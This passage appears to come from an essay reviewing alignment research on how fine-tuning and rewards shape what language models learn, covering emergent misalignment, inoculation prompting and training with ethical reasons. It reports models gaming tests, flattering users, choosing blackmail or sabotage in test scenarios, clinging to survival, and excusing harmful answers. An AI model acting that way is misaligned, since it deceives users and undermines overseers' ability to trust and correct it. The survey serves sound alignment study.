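A training method that treated rewards as evidence would need to settle how much the learner should trust their source. If the checker wrongly flags some honest replies, each error pushes ordinary training slightly in the wrong direction, but the correct verdicts usually outweigh the errors. A learner that reasoned like Radkani and colleagues' participants could do better by discounting the errors as a careless checker's mistakes. But if it started with a low opinion of the trainer, it could also take a correct penalty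 for lying as further evidence of bias and learn very little from it.

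## Language models taught the same conduct with different reasons

The policy-gradient update includes the situation in which the learner acted, but not what the trainer meant. For a language model, the situation is a text, which can include instructions, explanations or the purpose of a task. Researchers can therefore approve of the same replies in several copies of a model and change only the surrounding text. If the copies then behave differently in new situations, the approval alone did not determine what they learned.

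Most of these experiments use supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce finished replies. Training updates the model as if it had written each reply itself and received a reward of +1, although a person or another model usually wrote it.

### Insecure code, with and without a request

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained models on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied insecure code and gave no warning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the models then praised dictators and recommended crimes in response to questions unrelated to code. They gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 per cent on a list of 48. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to general misconduct "emergent misalignment".

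Betley's group also trained models on the same insecure code, but rewrote the users' messages to ask for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. The wider misconduct largely disappeared. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the group's explanation was that the request accounts for the insecure code without any malicious intention on the assistant's part.

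People reason in much the same way. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a programmer means harm. A malicious programmer would supply insecure code 90 per cent of the time, whether or not anyone asked for it. A well-meaning one would supply it by accident 5 per cent of the time, and on purpose 90 per cent of the time if a teacher asked for it. By Bayes' rule, insecure code that nobody requested raises the probability of malice from 10 to 67 per cent, while the same code written for the teacher leaves it at 10 per cent.

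Fine-tuning has no step that performs this calculation. But a language model has learned from human writing which sorts of character do which sorts of thing, and an update may strengthen whichever character best fits the example. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* offers some evidence for this from one 14-billion-parameter model. A small part of the model's internal activity, already present before fine-tuning, seemed to encode the bad character. Blocking it throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero.

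### Asking for the fault in advance

Two papers published in October 2025 describe inoculation prompting, a training method based on the teaching request. The trainer adds an instruction to the training examples asking for the fault that the replies contain, and leaves it out when the model is deployed.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) illustrates its method with a model trained on replies that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. The model picked up both habits. When the training examples also included the line "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered new questions in English but still often in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, it still often answered in Spanish but without the capitals.

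The same group found that the line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code and from replies that gamed their scoring. It also worked on a dataset that had produced some misalignment despite containing only harmless, eccentric tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The models still learned the insecure code and the odd tastes, so the instruction mainly affected how far the training generalized to other behavior.

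Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title, trained a model on conversations in which a user proposed a solution to an arithmetic problem and the assistant confirmed it with praise. The user was always right, so the model could have learned either to confirm correct solutions or to agree with the user, and it came to confirm wrong solutions too. Most instructions telling the model during training that the user was correct reduced this habit. In another experiment, every training reply was a program written to pass the one test the model could see rather than to solve the problem in general. After training with either of the two best instructions asking for such programs, the model wrote correct programs more often than it had before training.

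Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the fault less surprising, so training has less to change. A model with two adjustable numbers, b and w, shows how this could work. The number b is the assistant's log-odds of giving the false refund reply without the instruction (the natural logarithm of the probability of giving it divided by the probability of not giving it). An instruction to write a false reply for a staff exercise adds w to the log-odds. At the start, b is −2.9 and w is 5.9, so the assistant gives the false reply 5 per cent of the time without the instruction and 95 per cent with it.

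Now the trainer fine-tunes the assistant on the false reply until its probability reaches 99 per cent, which corresponds to log-odds of 4.6. The false reply and the approval are the same whether or not the examples include the instruction. If the examples lack it, b alone has to rise from −2.9 to 4.6, and the assistant will lie to 99 customers in a hundred. If they include it, the log-odds only have to rise from 3.0 to 4.6, and the update splits this rise equally between b and w. The assistant then lies to about 11 customers in a hundred when the instruction is absent.

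The instruction's meaning matters, at least in part. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, an instruction that closely resembled an effective one but did not mention errors in the code gave no protection. Wichers and colleagues found that instructions unrelated to the fault worked much worse. Tan's group also taught a model to associate the name Alice with capital letters and Bob with Spanish. Instructions that relied on one of these associations worked only after the model had learned it.

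But the method is sensitive to wording in ways a reader would not expect. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced flattery far more than "Respond as if the above solution is correct."

### Rewards for exploiting tests

Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the tests that check a program. The reward for passing those tests is ambiguous in the same way as the confirmed arithmetic solutions. It fits both the lesson that the assistant should solve the problem and the lesson that it should get past the checker by any means. If the instructions allow the exploit, the reward also fits the lesson that the assistant should follow instructions.

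Dubiński and colleagues report that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found the effect in reinforcement learning similar to its production training. Telling models that such exploits were acceptable substantially reduced the wider misconduct that followed from rewarding the exploits.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a similar result. Only the models that learned to exploit their tests became more misaligned in general. When the prompts presented the exploits as compatible with good behaviour, models that learned them scored about as well as those that never did.

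The researchers also tried giving the model the same permission by first training it on documents that presented such exploits as compatible with good behaviour. The model adopted this belief, stating it when questioned directly, defending it in debate and approving of its own exploits more than the original model did. But the documents did not prevent the wider misconduct once the model had learned to exploit the tests. The permission was less effective as a belief the model could repeat than as text present when it acted, which suggests that a model can state a reason without that reason shaping what it learns.

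Africa and Holmes (2026) note in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* that Anthropic used inoculation in some of the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview, two of its 2026 models. They also cite work by Wong and colleagues, which found that inoculation only partially protected against reward hacking in reinforcement learning.

### A permission that works as a cue

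If the instruction only changed where the model shows a fault, the fault should return with the instruction. The two-number model predicts this, because its assistant still lies 99 per cent of the time when somebody asks for a false reply. Dubiński and colleagues looked for conditions that bring the fault back in real models. They retested versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 trained to write insecure code for teaching purposes. These gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions, but 7.1 per cent of their answers were misaligned when the question came with a remark about preparing materials for a class. Versions trained on secure code stayed close to zero. The effect was much weaker in GPT-4o, where 0.3 per cent of answers were misaligned.

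Harmless instructions could also bring the misconduct back. GPT-4.1 models that had learned to write insecure code under the "malicious, evil assistant" line gave misaligned answers when told "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". That instruction had no such effect on the original model.

In one case, the training data mixed 90 answers that matched details of Hitler's life with 3,000 ordinary ones. Without inoculation, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler in 31 per cent of replies when questions followed the format of those 90 examples. Training with the line "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" nearly eliminated this when the line was absent from the prompt, but the rate was close to 100 per cent when it was present. Many of the models also adopted the persona when given the line "Never adopt any unexpected characters", even though it forbids doing so. The models had apparently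 learned to respond partly to the form of the sentence and the words it shared with the original.

A dataset of deliberately false trivia answers is closer to the refund case. The training instruction asked the model to answer trivia questions wrongly and everything else truthfully. When GPT-4.1 trained on answers from a different model, 21.6 per cent of its replies to the test questions were misaligned if the instruction was present. When it trained on its own answers, as in reinforcement learning, the figure was 11.6 per cent, and harmless variants of the instruction no longer triggered misconduct.

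Including written reasoning in the training data also reduced misalignment. Under the instruction, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 6.3 per cent of the time after training on false answers alone, and 3.1 per cent after training on the answers and the reasoning that had produced them. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that the reasoning extends the excuse, since it typically explains that the user wants a wrong answer.

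Because the fault attaches to a cue, Africa and Holmes teach the model a new word that stands for the fault, use it as the training instruction, and then remove it from the vocabulary so that users cannot type it. On risky advice about extreme sports, one model gave misaligned answers 32 per cent of the time when users typed the English instruction from an earlier method, but 0.1 per cent of the time after training with the new word. The technique failed for flattery and harassment. Africa and Holmes conclude that it hides the behaviour rather than deleting it. The result is useful to a developer, but a person who still deceived customers whenever he heard a certain word would not have learned why deceiving them is wrong.

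### Correct choices with and without reasons

Good conduct also leaves open which lesson the model learns. An assistant could tell the refund customer, "No refund has gone out yet," and either stop there or add that it won't say otherwise just to end the complaint, because she may be counting on the money. A grader that checks only accuracy passes both replies. But training on the longer reply also makes its reasons more likely, because they are part of the text that the update reinforces.

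*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), an account of Anthropic's own research, compares both kinds of training data. The researchers put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could pursue a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. It took the unethical option in 22 per cent of cases.

The researchers generated thousands of similar situations and had another language model keep only the transcripts in which the assistant declined the unethical option. Training on about 10,000 of these, or 30 million tokens, lowered the rate to 15 per cent. Selecting transcripts by their scores from a preference model, a reward model trained on people's comparisons of responses, worked even less well. Kutasov and colleagues think these scores were a poor guide to how an assistant should act in such situations.

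The researchers then generated responses under an added instruction, telling the model, for example, to be open about its reasoning or strongly opposed to deception. They deleted the instruction before training and again kept only transcripts in which the assistant declined. These responses tended to discuss the ethics of the choice, while earlier ones had often ignored the unethical option. Training on the best set brought the rate down to about 3 per cent. The method is the reverse of inoculation, in which the trainer adds an instruction so that a bad reply looks like obedience. Removing the instruction here makes the good reply and its reasons look like the assistant's own.

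| Training text for Claude Sonnet 4 | Approximate size in tokens | Unethical choices |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Responses selected only for the correct choice | 30 million | 15% |
| Correct choice with ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
| Correct choice with ethical reasoning, larger set | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | 1% |
| The same kind of advice without the final rewrite | – | 19% |

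In the advice dataset, a user describes a problem in which breaking a norm or evading oversight would help with a reasonable goal, and the assistant, which faces no temptation itself, advises on it. Three million tokens of this advice reduced the unethical choices as much as 85 million tokens of situations built to resemble the tests. The model trained on advice also did best overall on a broader assessment of misconduct. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on situations resembling the tests, almost never resorted to blackmail in those tests but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later Claude models.

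In the last step of preparing the advice, Claude reread each conversation alongside the relevant part of its constitution and rewrote the reply to fit it better. The constitution is Anthropic's description of the character and values it wants Claude to have. Without the rewriting step, the rate of unethical choices was 19 per cent, hardly better than with no added training. Leaving out an earlier step, which improved the users' questions, raised the rate only to 2 per cent.

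These figures do not isolate the effect of reasons. A rewrite that brings a reply closer to a long document about character could improve its tact, thoroughness and advice as well as its explanation. The responses with ethical reasoning came from different instructions, so they probably differed in other ways. Kutasov and colleagues repeated some comparisons with exactly 8,000 transcripts in each set and got similar results, which rules out the number of examples as the explanation, but not their quality. A cleaner test would keep each reply's decision and advice fixed and only add or remove the reasons.

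Most of the training also used text and no reward. The researchers report similar effects from using the same situations in reinforcement learning, but give no figures. In that setting, the reward would still be a number, and the reasons would have to come from the model's own replies.

### One set of cheeses and two values

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, on documents about how an assistant should behave and why. One copy's documents explained a preference for certain cheeses by the value of affordability, while the other's explained the same preference by loyalty to America. The researchers then trained both copies on identical conversations in which the assistant expressed these preferences, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie.

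The copy that had read about affordability came to prefer cheaper and more accessible things in art, transport and fashion. The copy that had read about America took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies that read the documents but never saw the conversations about cheese adopted the values less strongly, so the documents and the conversations each contributed. Four repetitions of the training gave consistent results.

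The conversations alone were consistent with either value, and also with a taste in cheese that reflected no broader value. As with a punishment that two reasons explain equally well, more of the same examples could not have changed the odds between the two values. The documents did change them, so the text surrounding a verdict can help settle which lesson to draw when the verdict leaves that open.

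The cheese experiment is a toy example, but Li and colleagues also applied the method to situations like those in *Teaching Claude Why*. They trained a model first on documents explaining why an assistant should not cling to its own survival or goals, then on conversations that followed these principles. The rate of unethical actions fell from 68 to 5 per cent in one 32-billion-parameter model and from 54 to 7 per cent in another. Models trained on conversations with written reasoning but without the documents had rates of 48 and 14 per cent. With many more conversations, the second model's rate fell to almost zero with or without the documents, so enough good examples can sometimes make up for missing documents.

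They also compared three versions of a document with the same five rules. One only stated the rules, another explained the values behind them, and a third, as long as the second, added more detailed rules. Both longer versions led to better conduct in unfamiliar situations. Models trained on the bare rules sometimes reinterpreted a rule to justify a harmful act. In the first of the two models, this happened in 20 per cent of cases with the bare rules, 12 per cent with the extra rules and 2 per cent with the explanations. The forbidden-toy studies found a similar advantage for children who heard a reason, though for both children and models the reason also gave more information about what the rule covered.

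### Rewards that contradict the reasons

A later experiment found much less benefit from explanations. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, on three versions of a constitution with five rules. Three rules covered honesty, avoiding harm and not gaming evaluations, and the other two set arbitrary preferences for listed cheeses and for America. One version gave no reasons. Another said that the rules applied because the constitution assigned them. The third justified the other four rules by the preference for America. For example, it said the assistant should avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust.

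The models could state the reasons they had learned. When asked about a choice, one cited its constitution and another cited benefits to America. The researchers then rewarded them for breaking the rules. One test rewarded answers to harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to 8 per cent of such requests before this training and 82 per cent after 60 steps. The versions with constitutions had reached 60 per cent by then, and after 120 steps all three versions were about equally harmful.

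The constitutions did affect how the models justified their harmful answers. In 92 per cent of those answers, the models trained on a constitution first argued that their rules did not apply, for example because the weapon was "just a small weapon". The original model, given the same rewards, did this in 34 per cent of its harmful answers. The model with a value behind its rules made such excuses about as often as the one with no reasons.

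Rewards for exploiting flawed tests had a similar effect. Models taught the assigned rules and models taught the value-based ones both learned to exploit coding tasks, and the difference between them was no larger than the difference between repeated runs of the same training. On short text tasks unlike the coding ones, both still gamed the scoring about half as often as the original model. So some effects of the earlier training persisted outside the conduct that the rewards favoured, but the reasons given in that training made little difference.

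The results are compatible with Li and colleagues', whose cheese conversations fitted both explanations, so the documents could determine which one the model learned. Khursheed and colleagues' rewards, by contrast, contradicted the rules under every explanation. Reasons seem able to shape what a model learns when the verdicts fit more than one explanation, but in Khursheed and colleagues' experiment they did not prevail over verdicts that contradicted them.

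The reasons were also poor. Someone who avoids harm because it would damage America's standing is like the shop owner who objects to lies because they drive customers away. That reason leaves out the person harmed, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether a moral reason would have held up better. It also used a single model of modest size and one constitution-training run for each version, and Khursheed and colleagues describe parts of their reward scheme as very contrived.

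### Learning from reasons and being at fault

Anthropic and its collaborators produced most of the evidence that explanations help. Kutasov works there, Li took part in the company's fellowship programme, and Claude models wrote much of the training text and scored many of the results. Roger, who supervised the less favourable study, also works at Anthropic. The inoculation results depend less on Anthropic, since most of Tan and Dubiński's co-authors work elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues say that other organisations may not get the same effects, and they do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit tests when training rewards doing so.

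Even the explanations that clearly worked did not blame the model. The advice dataset taught Claude about users' dilemmas, and Claude was trained on the cheese documents before it had done anything they could have criticised. A person may similarly become more honest by reading a novel about a liar, without being accused of lying. Hieronymi describes blame as concerning the regard that a particular agent showed somebody in a particular act, whereas most of these experiments used text about an imagined assistant, a rule or another person's problem.

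The insecure code experiment is closer to how people judge each other. The request that changed what the model learned would also excuse a human programmer, because it shows that he meant to help a teacher and not to harm a user. But the model learned from code that others had written, and the trainers taught it to produce insecure code without that request and never told it that doing so was wrong. They had neither stated nor rewarded the malice that seemed to spread through its answers.
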